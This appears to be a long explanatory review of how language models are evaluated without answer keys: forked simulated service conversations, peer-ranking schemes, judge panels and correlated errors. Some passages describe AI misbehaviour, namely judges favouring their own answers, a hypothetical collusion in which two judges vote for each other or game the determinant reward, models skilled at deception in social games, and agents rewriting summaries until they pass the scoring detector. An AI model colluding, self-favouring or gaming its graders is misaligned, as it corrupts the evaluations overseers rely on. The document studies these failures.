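To study these errors, researchers gave two copies of the model Gemma 4 31B the instructions that human role-players had received for an earlier dataset, STAR. One copy played the service agent and followed a set workflow, and the other played the user. This produced 2,134 conversations that followed the procedure, across 24 tasks such as booking a ride or scheduling a doctor's appointment.

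They then replayed each conversation from the same random seed, so that it began in the same way apart from minor rewordings, and slipped a hidden instruction to the service agent partway through. This is the fork. In a conversation with eight agent turns, the forks come at turns 1, 3, 5 and 7. The hidden instruction took one of four forms:

- Follow the workflow of a different task. A user who wants to view a flat is asked for a budget and offered a search.
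- Keep the right workflow but take the steps badly, by skipping, repeating or reordering them.
- Replace the goal, for example by collecting feedback instead of making the booking.
- Keep the goal but add a competing demand, such as confirming every detail.

Four forms of deviation at four positions give 16 forks per conversation and 36,278 conversations in total, including the originals. Since the researchers know where each fork went wrong, they can test methods for detecting the deviation. They did not measure how often agents deviate on their own.

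One test measured whether a method could rank four forks of the same conversation by how far they departed from the original. A fork at the first turn should rank as the most different. The researchers scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses. Comparing one summary of each whole conversation gave scores between 0.52 and 0.75, depending on the encoder (the model that turns text into numbers). Matching each turn with its closest counterpart in the other conversation gave scores between 0.81 and 0.85. Two conversations about the same booking use much the same words, so summaries of their content can be similar even when the conversations unfold differently.

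Another test measured how well detectors could find the fork, the turn at which a conversation first went wrong. The simplest successful detectors sorted turns into types, learned from correct conversations which types usually follow which, and flagged unlikely sequences. They caught 93% to 95% of the forked conversations and were off by about two turns on average in locating the fork, counting both speakers' turns. Five language models that read the complete conversation, but had no description of the procedure, caught 72% to 83% and were off by 4.5 to 6.5 turns.

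That comparison favours the detectors, which had learned from correct examples of the same tasks, while the language models had to guess the company's procedure. When Burdisso and colleagues gave the models the workflow, they located the fork about as well as the detectors, with an average error of 1.8 to 2.6 turns. However, they also raised false alarms on 17% to 82% of the correct conversations. The detectors raised false alarms on 12% to 16%, although the researchers had set one detector's false-alarm rate to about 5% on the conversations it learned from.

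The simulated user's behaviour may make errors easier to detect. In the paper's examples, the user objects at once when the agent goes wrong ("What?! Which one?!"), and an objection is itself an unusual turn. A real customer who doesn't know the procedure might just answer the wrong question. Competing demands disturb the conversation less obviously and were much harder to locate. The detectors were off by about four turns on average, compared with one for replaced goals.

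### When the simulated user makes the mistake

The main objection to all these tests is that the user is also a language model. A simulated customer may drop its request for an aisle seat, invent an order number, accept an offer it was instructed to refuse, or end the conversation early. The agent then fails because of the customer's error. Other errors make the agent look better than it is, such as when the customer volunteers a detail that the agent should have asked for. In interviews by Kim and colleagues, agents playing people contradicted themselves more than real people did, which suggests that such lapses are common in long conversations.

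How much a simulated user's mistake matters depends on what the test measures. In HalluHard, the simulated user only has to ask a sensible question, and an odd question matters little unless it contains a false premise. In τ-bench, one wrong detail from the user can change the final database.

Errors by the simulated customer lower scores more when the agent must succeed on every one of several runs. If the customer spoils one run in 20 at random, a perfect agent scores 95% on single runs but only about 66% on pass^8. A mistake in the task itself, such as the faulty answer keys in τ-bench's airline set, makes the agent fail every run and so lowers both scores by the same amount. Some of the inconsistency that researchers attribute to agents may therefore come from the simulated customers.

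Burdisso and colleagues measured how well a simulated service agent, rather than a simulated customer, follows its script. Thirty people judged 428 conversations. They confirmed the injected behaviour in 91% of forks; in the other 9%, the agent apparently did not follow the instruction or followed it too subtly to notice. They placed the start of the behaviour within one turn of the fork in 77% of cases. Before the fork, the agent followed the correct workflow in 95% of cases. These are good results for short service conversations with detailed instructions, but an error rate of 5% or 9% is large enough to distort a measure such as pass^8 if simulated customers are no more dependable.

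Test designers can reduce these errors by writing the conversation in advance, as Lu and colleagues did, and having experts check it. They can also restrict what the simulated user is able to do. τ²-bench ties the customer to a simulated phone, so the customer reads the signal strength from the device instead of making it up. Designers can also review the transcripts afterwards. Burdisso and colleagues calibrated a judge on their human annotations and used it to check the whole dataset. They did not use the model that had generated the conversations as the judge, since it might miss its own mistakes.

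Discarding runs that a review finds were spoiled by the simulated user's mistakes can also bias the results. A confused agent tends to prolong a conversation, which gives the simulated user more chances to make mistakes. When this happens, the discarded runs include a disproportionate share of the agent's failures, and the agent looks more reliable than it is.

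## Can models rank one another's truthfulness without an answer key?

Fan and colleagues could grade answers to new questions only because they made the tested models cite sources, and τ-bench compares the final database with a correct one. Many open questions, such as how divorce affects children, have no reference answer, so several research groups have tried having models grade each other instead. The resulting rankings depend on the models' opinions, so they measure truthfulness only to the extent that those opinions are accurate.

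### Models that set exams for each other

A single judge model can be a poor substitute for an answer key. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, Bai, Ying and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 mark 100 of LLaMA's answers to Natural Questions, and 18 of its verdicts were wrong. They attribute the errors mainly to gaps in GPT-4's knowledge. They therefore had GPT-4 write the questions too, so that it could stick to subjects within its knowledge. It wrote 10,000 questions across 1,000 domains. Human experts checked GPT-4's own answers to 100 of them and found no errors.

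If the examining model asks only questions it can answer itself, the exam can't show that another model can answer more. The exam was also too easy for models trained for conversation. GPT-4 gave full marks to 99.3% of ChatGPT's answers and to 96.5% of those from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. On factual recall questions, Vicuna got full marks 90% of the time, and LLaMA-65B, a larger model without conversational training, got them 88% of the time. On analysis questions, the figures were 98% and 48%. The marking criteria included coherence and comprehensiveness as well as accuracy, so most of Vicuna's lead probably had little to do with truthfulness.

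In peer examination, each model takes a turn as examiner, writing questions and grading the other models' answers. A vote then combines the results. Bai and colleagues used GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude-instant, Bard and Vicuna-13B as examiners. They report that using several examiners produced more varied questions and balanced the examiners' biases. But a simple vote gives every examiner equal weight, so Vicuna-13B's grades count as much as GPT-4's.

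### Weighting judges by their own rank

Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, give the better models more say, on the assumption that a model that answers well also judges well. All the models answer the same questions. Each model then compares the answers in pairs, including pairs that contain its own answer. It sees each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour the answer they read first. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The ranking is then calculated in four steps:

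1. Give every judge the same weight.
2. Score each model by its average win rate across the judges, using their weights.
3. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then divide each by their sum. The results are the judges' new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

Step 2 can be written as

score(c) = Σ α(r) × W(r, c), summed over all judges r,

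where α(r) is the weight of judge r and W(r, c) is the win rate that judge r gives to model c.

The table shows invented win rates for three models that all prefer their own answers.

| Judge | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

With equal weights, A scores 0.63, B 0.47 and C 0.40. Rescaling turns these into 1, 0.29 and 0, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.78, 0.22 and 0. In the second iteration the scores are 0.83, 0.47 and 0.20, and the weights become 0.70, 0.30 and 0. Further iterations bring the weights to two thirds, one third and zero, with final scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

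C's high score for itself no longer counts. A's score for itself counts twice as much as B's score for A, so A finishes on 0.8 although the other two judges gave it only 0.6 and 0.4. The weighting removes self-preference at the bottom of the ranking but can amplify it at the top. Li and colleagues tried ignoring each model's judgments of itself but found that this worked less well.

The rescaling also gives the lowest-ranked judge a weight of zero, however small the gap between the scores. For example, scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 would produce weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

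PRD's rankings agreed better with human rankings than a single judge's did. In a second procedure in the paper, two judges discuss which of two answers is better, paying most attention to unsupported information. This also improved agreement with people, but the judge that went first was less likely to change its choice, so the verdict depends partly on which model goes first.

### Finding the worst of three

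Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, start from the idea that an expert and a reasonably knowledgeable person can both recognize a novice. They take three models at a time and have each one judge the other two. If two models rate the third as worse, it drops out and another model takes its place. Repeating this produces a full ranking. However, a judge can favour whichever answer is closer to its own.

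The paper gives a condition that guarantees the right result. Suppose the best model is right on 90% of questions and the second best on 80%. Since the best is wrong on only 10%, the two must both be right, and so agree, on at least 70%. If no two models ever give the same wrong answer, the third model can agree with either of them only when it is right. A third model with an accuracy below 70% must therefore lose both votes. In general, with accuracies p₁ > p₂ > p₃, the worst model is sure to lose if

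p₃ < p₁ + p₂ − 1 − m,

where m is the largest share of questions on which two models give the same wrong answer. If m is 20%, the third model's accuracy has to be below 50%.

The method can succeed even when the condition isn't met. In the paper's example, accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40% just miss the condition, but the method still identifies the worst model. However, it isn't guaranteed to do so for models of similar ability. If the accuracies were 90%, 89% and 88%, the third would have to be below 79% to meet the condition, even if the models shared no errors.

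Dhurandhar and colleagues expect m to be small for long answers, because there are many ways to get a paragraph wrong. They tested the method on 40 models' summaries of news articles and report rankings close to those produced using reference summaries. Both rankings were based on overlap in two-word sequences, so one wrong number would barely lower a summary's score. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a ranking by similarity to a reference, which is a weaker result than recovering a ranking by truthfulness.

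### Voting rules and rewards

Newer methods borrow from game theory and voting theory. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six OpenAI and Anthropic models rank one another's answers, with names removed and the order shuffled, then combined the rankings using several voting rules. One of these, the Kemeny–Young rule, chooses the order that contradicts the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences. If two judges rank the answers A, B, C and a third ranks them C, A, B, the rule gives A, B, C, which contradicts only two of the third judge's preferences.

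On a set of general questions, the Kemeny–Young rankings had an average correlation of 0.37 with a human ranking, compared with 0.31 for the best single judge. The correlation varied widely between questions. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, which may be false but well written. Agreement was strongest on tasks with clear right answers, such as mathematics, where an answer key is also easiest to obtain.

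Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, focus on how judges are rewarded for their verdicts. An earlier design, the consensus game, rewarded an answering model and a judge for agreeing, so both could earn the reward by endorsing the same false answer. Chen and colleagues use several judges and a reward that they can't earn just by agreeing.

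Each judge labels a batch of answers as right or wrong. The method splits the batch in two and, for each half and each pair of judges, counts the answers that both labeled right (a), only the first labeled right (b), only the second labeled right (c), and neither labeled right (d). It calculates ad − bc, the determinant of this two-by-two table, for each half and multiplies the two results. A judge's reward is the sum of these products over all its peers.

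Suppose each half contains four answers. If two judges call the same two answers right and the same two wrong in each half, each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 and the product is 16. If both judges call every answer right, each determinant is 4 × 0 − 0 = 0, so their score is 0 even though they agree on every answer.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a judge maximizes its expected reward by reporting what it believes. A judge that always reports the opposite of its belief earns just as much, because both determinants change sign and their product stays the same. The method keeps judges close to their initial behaviour to guard against this.

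In the experiments, three judges, each with about 7 billion parameters, adjusted their verdicts over ten rounds. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their majority vote was right on 70.7% of questions, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative method. Much of the gain came from the two weaker judges, whose accuracy rose from 42% and 46% to about 69%, while the strongest judge's rose from 63% to 68%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority vote was right on 22.5%, compared with 18.1% for the best alternative. Both figures are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

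### When judges share a misconception

All these methods can reward a wrong answer if enough judges share it. Suppose that B and C answer that an octahedron has eight vertices, while A correctly answers six. As judges under PRD, B and C each prefer the other's answer to A's and rate their own two answers as a tie. A prefers its own answer. With equal weights, A scores 0.33 and the others 0.58. Reweighting then cuts A's weight to zero, which removes the only correct judge, and A's score falls to zero in the second iteration.

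PRD calculates its weights over a whole set of questions, so a single misconception wouldn't have this effect. But a model would still lose points on any question where it was right and most of the others shared an error. The more often that happened, the less its judgment would count on other questions.

Triplet ranking can eliminate the best model in the same way. Suppose A is right on 70% of questions, while B and C are right on the same 50% and give identical wrong answers to the rest. B and C agree on everything, and neither agrees with A on more than half of the questions, so both vote A the worst. Kemeny–Young follows the majority on each pair of answers whenever those majorities form a consistent order, so its ranking would also match theirs.

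The determinant reward can't tell shared knowledge from shared error either, because its tables record only whether the judges' labels match. Chen and colleagues' proof assumes that judges' beliefs are independent once the truth is known, and they justify this by noting that the judges run separately. Running separately prevents the judges from copying one another, but they may have learned the same misconception in training. (How often models share errors, and how much a panel's votes are worth as a result, can be measured only with a key.)

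The best defence of peer ranking is that comparing answers is sometimes easier than producing them. A model that would have said "eight" might change its answer after reading one that lists the six vertices. The method of choosing the answer closest to the judge's own loses this advantage.

In most of these designs the judges are also contestants, which can create a conflict of interest. Gao and colleagues found that models favoured their own answers even with the names removed, though combining the rankings reduced the effect. Deliberate collusion would be harder to correct. If B and C agreed to vote for each other, PRD's arithmetic would be the same as in the octahedron example. Two judges could also earn the full determinant reward by marking answers with an even number of words right and those with an odd number wrong, provided that each half of the batch contained both kinds. Using outside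 judges would remove the conflict of interest but not the shared misconceptions.

### Two truths and one lie

*Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* (2026) adapts a party game into a tournament between models. Each model serves as both generator and detector. The generator writes two true statements and one lie, and another model, the detector, tries to pick out the lie. The results form a matrix of generators against detectors, which is used to calculate two scores for each model. LieScore measures how hard the model's lies are to detect, and DetectScore measures how reliably it detects other models' lies.

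For example, if one detector catches 50% of a model's lies and another catches 60%, the model fools them 45% of the time on average. Random guessing would catch a third. The paper reports only preliminary experiments with several open models. The design is attractive because the models keep producing new material, and their lies should get harder to detect as the models improve.

The game has an answer key, but the generator writes it. Suppose a generator's two "true" statements include the claim that an octahedron has eight vertices. A well-informed detector would see two false statements and might choose the octahedron claim, which the game would mark as a miss. The hallucination would raise the generator's LieScore and lower the detector's DetectScore, even though the detector had found a real error. Checking the "true" statements against a source would prevent this, but it would bring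 back the external answer key.

Skill at lying is weak evidence about unintended errors, because a model usually knows that its lie is false. A model might get a high LieScore because it knows its subject well, or because it chooses subjects too obscure for others to check. When Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3 examine its own answers, invented ones were usually easier to expose than genuine mistakes.

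Lying and detecting lies also seem to be separate skills. In *WOLF*, a test based on the social deduction game Werewolf, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues note that models can deceive convincingly but are still weak at detecting deception. *Among Us*, which uses a similar game, compared 18 models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at producing deception than at detecting it. A ranking that combined LieScore and DetectScore could therefore give a model that is good at lying about the same rank as one that is good at fact-checking.

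DetectScore is closer to what a test of truthfulness needs, since recognizing a false statement often takes knowledge, but a detector can also rely on style. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test built around common misconceptions, and found that surface features alone could distinguish true answers from false ones with 69% accuracy. Removing the most revealing pairs of answers lowered accuracy to 52%, close to chance. Similarly, a detector could identify a lie without any knowledge of the subject if the lie is longer or more specific than the two truths beside it.

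### Charging for the cost of accuracy

In another contest, the Multi-Agent System Hallucination Quest (MAS-HQ), agents compete without judging each other. Two agents summarize the same 800 or so news articles, one in the original order (seat A) and the other in reverse (seat B). A separate model trained to detect unsupported statements then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article. *The Cost of Knowing* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between this score and experts' judgments of 100 summaries.

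After each summary, an agent can continue to the next article or go back and rewrite its lowest-scoring summary. Reviewing costs resources and has a second price: the opponent gets to see a snapshot of the reviewing agent's state, such as its worst score and the tokens it has used. The opponent can then decide whether to do more reviews itself or save money. The final score is

Q = average over articles of (α × H − β × P),

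where H is the consistency score and P is the cost penalty. P depends on four quantities: calls to the model, tokens, reviews and running time. An earlier version of *The Cost of Knowing*, submitted to the conference ICLR 2026, explains that each quantity is divided by the larger of the two agents' values and that the four ratios are then added up. P is therefore 4 for an agent that uses more of everything.

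Both versions give α as 1 and β as 0.01, but the published summarization scores fit the formula only if β is 0.1. In the first match in the table, the four ratios for seat A add up to about 3.89, and its Q-score is below its consistency score by a tenth of that, 0.389. The last column shows who would have won with the stated β of 0.01, recalculated from the published costs.

| Seat A against seat B | Consistency, A / B | Published Q-score, A / B | Published winner | Winner if β = 0.01 |
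|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini against itself | 0.9103 / 0.9132 | 0.5217 / 0.5132 | A | B |
| Qwen-Max against itself | 0.9030 / 0.8994 | 0.5101 / 0.5070 | A | A |
| DeepSeek-V3 against itself | 0.8860 / 0.8894 | 0.4860 / 0.5051 | B | B |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against itself | 0.9026 / 0.9016 | 0.5026 / 0.5273 | B | B |
| Grok-3 against itself | 0.9070 / 0.9049 | 0.5070 / 0.5337 | B | B |
| GPT-4o-mini against Grok-3 | 0.9105 / 0.9035 | 0.5401 / 0.5445 | B | A |
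| Grok-3 against GPT-4o-mini | 0.9036 / 0.9092 | 0.5278 / 0.5419 | B | B |

When GPT-4o-mini and Grok-3 played each other, the agent in seat B won in both orders, by only 0.004 and 0.014. Two copies of Grok-3 differed by a larger gap, 0.027, so the seat can matter more than the model. With the stated weight, GPT-4o-mini would have won both matches. Li and colleagues repeated GPT-4o-mini's match against itself 100 times and got nearly the same scores each time. This rules out chance as the explanation for the gap between the two agents, but it doesn't show that one is better, since both run on the same model.

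The July 2026 version keeps the original match results but shifts the emphasis from the strategies that emerge from competition to cost, and it describes the game theory as vocabulary only. It also adds matches with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In these, two copies of the same model again finished within 0.007 of each other, and GPT-5 beat GPT-4o-mini by 0.011.

The new version's main example compares a competing agent with one that works alone and uses the best of four attempts. The solo agent has a higher consistency score (0.917 against 0.910) but a lower Q-score (0.517 against 0.522), and it uses more than four times as many tokens. However, the published scores don't penalize it for the extra tokens. The penalty for solo agents is exactly 0.4 whether they make one, two or four attempts, apparently because each agent's token use is compared only with itself.

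Measuring every agent's resource use relative to that of the four-attempt agent gives a much clearer result. The competing agent would then score 0.815 to the four-attempt agent's 0.517 with a weight of 0.1, and 0.901 to 0.877 with a weight of 0.01, so making four attempts is inefficient by this measure. But a solo agent that makes one attempt would score 0.812 and 0.904, almost the same as the competing agent. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that competition itself makes agents more efficient.

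The rule that reveals an agent's state is also hard to evaluate. When Li and colleagues switched it off, both agents scored 0.5081. Two separate runs would rarely tie to four decimal places on a score that includes running time, so the tie shouldn't count as evidence that the rule drives the competition until someone explains it.

Reviewing raised the consistency scores, for example from 0.861 to 0.910 for GPT-4o-mini in seat A of its match against itself. But the same detector chose which summaries to rewrite and scored the new versions, so some of the improvement may come from rewriting summaries until they passed that detector. Scoring them with a second detector that the agents have no access to would show how much.

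## How many independent opinions does a panel of model judges provide?

A panel is a group of judges that vote separately, usually with the majority deciding. Peer rankings go wrong when several judges share a misconception. To find out how often that happens, researchers give a panel questions with known answers and compare the judges' mistakes. If nine judges make the same mistakes, their nine votes provide little more information than one.

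### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical case for voting in 1785. Suppose an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability, above one half, and they err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

If nine voters are each right 68% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least five of them are:

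P(correct majority) = Σ C(9, i) × 0.68^i × 0.32^(9−i), summed from i = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.87.

A majority of three such voters would be right 76% of the time. The theorem also implies that voting lowers accuracy when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

The reverse case matters because a judge's accuracy varies from question to question. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on four questions in five, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, where a misconception leads most of them astray. Each judge's average is still 68%, but a majority of nine is now right about 79% of the time, and no number of extra judges can raise that above 80%. Even though these judges vote separately, their errors are correlated. (Discussion between judges can make them less independent still.)

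### Three small judges against a large one

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, made an influential case for panels when many evaluations used GPT-4 as the only judge. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three cheaper models from different companies. In the question-answering tests, each judge saw the reference answer and decided whether a model's answer matched it.

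Cohen's kappa measures how closely the verdicts agreed with those of human annotators, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The panel scored higher than GPT-4 on Natural Questions (0.763 to 0.627), TriviaQA (0.906 to 0.841) and HotpotQA (0.867 to 0.830), and cost between an eighth and a seventh as much.

Much of this gain came from the choice of judges, not the voting. Haiku alone scored 0.749, 0.894 and 0.873 on the three sets, beating GPT-4 on all of them and the panel on one. GPT-4 also did better on Natural Questions, at 0.725, when prompted not to overthink.

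Voting did help offset individual biases. On one question set, each judge inflated its own score more than the other judges did. On another, the panel's errors in estimating different models' accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 judging alone.

### Counting effective votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters that would provide as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. The concept comes from survey statistics, where a pollster learns less from interviewing ten people on the same street than from interviewing ten people from all over the country.

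Researchers calculate the correlation between judges' errors by recording a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right, then correlating these records for every pair of judges. The correlation is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. Two judges that are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on about 10% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.391, they are both wrong on about 19%.

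Averaging k independent votes reduces the variance to 1/k of a single vote's. If the votes have a mean correlation of ρ, the variance falls only to (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would reduce it by the same amount:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

A panel of k judges with mean correlation ρ provides k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) effective votes. For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would provide fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

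### Nine judges, two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured that correlation on nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets in the ChaosNLI collection. 100 people had labelled each item, and Kohli used their most common label as the correct answer. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether a sentence such as "A man is carrying a guitar" implies, contradicts or leaves open a second, such as "The man is a musician". In AlphaNLI, it chooses which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations.

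A fourth test used 1,000 items from RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel correct, % | Best judge correct, % | Predicted if independent, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The predictions come from a simulation. Kohli estimated how often each judge confuses one label with another, separately for items that people found easy, medium and hard, and then drew the nine votes independently at those rates. On MNLI, the judges were right about 68% of the time on average, but the panel's predicted accuracy is 94%. This is well above the 87% from Condorcet's formula because wrong votes can split between two labels, so four correct votes win if the other five divide three to two.

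The real panel fell 22 points short of that prediction. Items that are hard for people explain only about 7% of the shortfall, so the models mostly share difficulties that people don't have.

All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. If the judges' errors were independent, all nine would be expected to be wrong on less than one item. On 29 of the 51, all nine chose the same wrong label, so a unanimous verdict was right 90.9% of the time (290 of 319).

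Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness barely changed the number of effective votes on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Kohli estimates that panels of people would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, based on drawing ten labels per item at random from the pooled human annotations. The estimate is probably too high, because the answer key is the most common label among the same annotators. A misconception that most annotators share is therefore scored as correct, while one that most models share can be scored as an error.

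### Why better vote counting did not help

Kohli also tried three alternatives to a simple majority vote. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, without an answer key. It assumes that judges err independently given the correct answer, so it rates judges that share mistakes as accurate. On MNLI it scored 70.7%, slightly worse than the majority vote. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy gave 72.2%. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which chose weights to cancel out correlated errors, raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on RewardBench but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on AlphaNLI.

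Kohli concludes that the problem is the votes, not how they are combined. But at least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so a method that picked a correct judge whenever there was one would have scored 94.9%, higher than the majority vote. A fixed weight can reflect that Qwen3-32B is right more often than GPT-4o overall, but it can't identify the items on which GPT-4o is right and Qwen3-32B is wrong.

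The same gap appears with other kinds of questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of items, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested four routers, which try to predict from a question which model will answer it best. The most successful router captured about 9% of the possible gain over always using the best model, a result indistinguishable from zero. One router was a language model given a description of every candidate's strengths, and it chose the best overall model every time.

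### Different companies, similar mistakes

Models tend to fail on the same questions and to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions mostly have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

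Models agree on wrong answers partly because some wrong options are more tempting than others, which raises agreement above chance even between unrelated models. Faulty answer keys may also contribute, since two models that both give the right answer to a miskeyed question count as sharing an error.

More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also showed that shared errors lead a judge that grades by its own answers to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The judge also underrates stronger models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

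The evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies, the usual remedy, makes their opinions more independent. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, and models from different companies averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes.

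*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference. Its panel checked whether a product's description supports a stated attribute, such as "colour: silver". The panel combined seven models from different companies with three prompts each, for 21 configurations. The correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, with a mean of 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes. But a "family" here is a single model with three prompts, so the comparison mainly shows that a new model adds more independence than a new prompt. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8% accuracy on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

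Lower correlation also doesn't guarantee fewer shared errors, as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims, and if it is 0.26, they both accept 8.2%. If the second judge comes from another family but accepts 25% of false claims, the share that both accept rises to 9.5%, even with the correlation at 0.26.

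Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in 15 open models. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

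Panels of newer models also provide few independent opinions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) repeated the measurement on the same three ChaosNLI datasets with 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By the same formula, the 32 judges supplied between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes.

Li and colleagues had more success changing the panel's members. Starting from the five or seven most accurate judges, they replaced at most two strong but redundant members with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a separate measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%. The accuracy gains are small, and they might not appear on new items because Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items.

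The correlation can be far higher than in any of these panels. When Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models predicted share prices in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models counted as only 1.03 effective votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for independent models. A shared habit can produce a correlation this high without any shared knowledge. For example, three models that recommended buying every share would always be right or wrong together.

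### Thirty agents and one branch name

Agents that run on the same model can also make identical choices when there is no right answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started at the same time to build a computer game together. Each could name its own branch (a separate copy of the code to work on), and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents wrote short stories without any guidance on the subject, and several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

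Agents differ only in their context, tools and underlying model, so agents that share all three tend to act alike. They may choose the same branch name, which is a nuisance, but if one makes a bad decision, the others are also likely to make it. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

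Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and often run on different models. A panel made up of one model run nine times with the same prompt has neither source of variety.

### What the effective number leaves out

Two panels can have the same effective number of votes and very different accuracy. Suppose three judges are each wrong on half of the questions, and no two judges' errors are correlated. The formula gives three effective votes. But this is possible in at least two ways:

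- On a quarter of the questions nobody is wrong, and on the rest exactly two judges are. The majority is right 25% of the time.
- On a quarter of the questions all three are wrong, and on the rest exactly one judge is. The majority is right 75% of the time.

Chen likewise points out that pairwise correlations can't determine the share of questions on which every model fails. That share limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the models' answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 5.2%, more than twice the share predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to their correlations.

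Question format also matters. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, every model failed on ten of them. Even a poor model sometimes guesses correctly when given options, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together when they write free answers.

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that an average over all items also doesn't show where an extra vote would matter. On MNLI, Kohli's judges split five to four between two labels on 116 of the 1,000 items, and the majority was right on only 47% of these. Another judge that was reliable on such items would be valuable even if it agreed with the panel on every other item.

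The main objection to Kohli's result is that ChaosNLI items often have no clearly correct label. Whether a man with a guitar is a musician depends partly on how strictly one reads the question, and a panel that reads it differently from most annotators is counted as wrong. But even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel provided only 2.67 effective votes.

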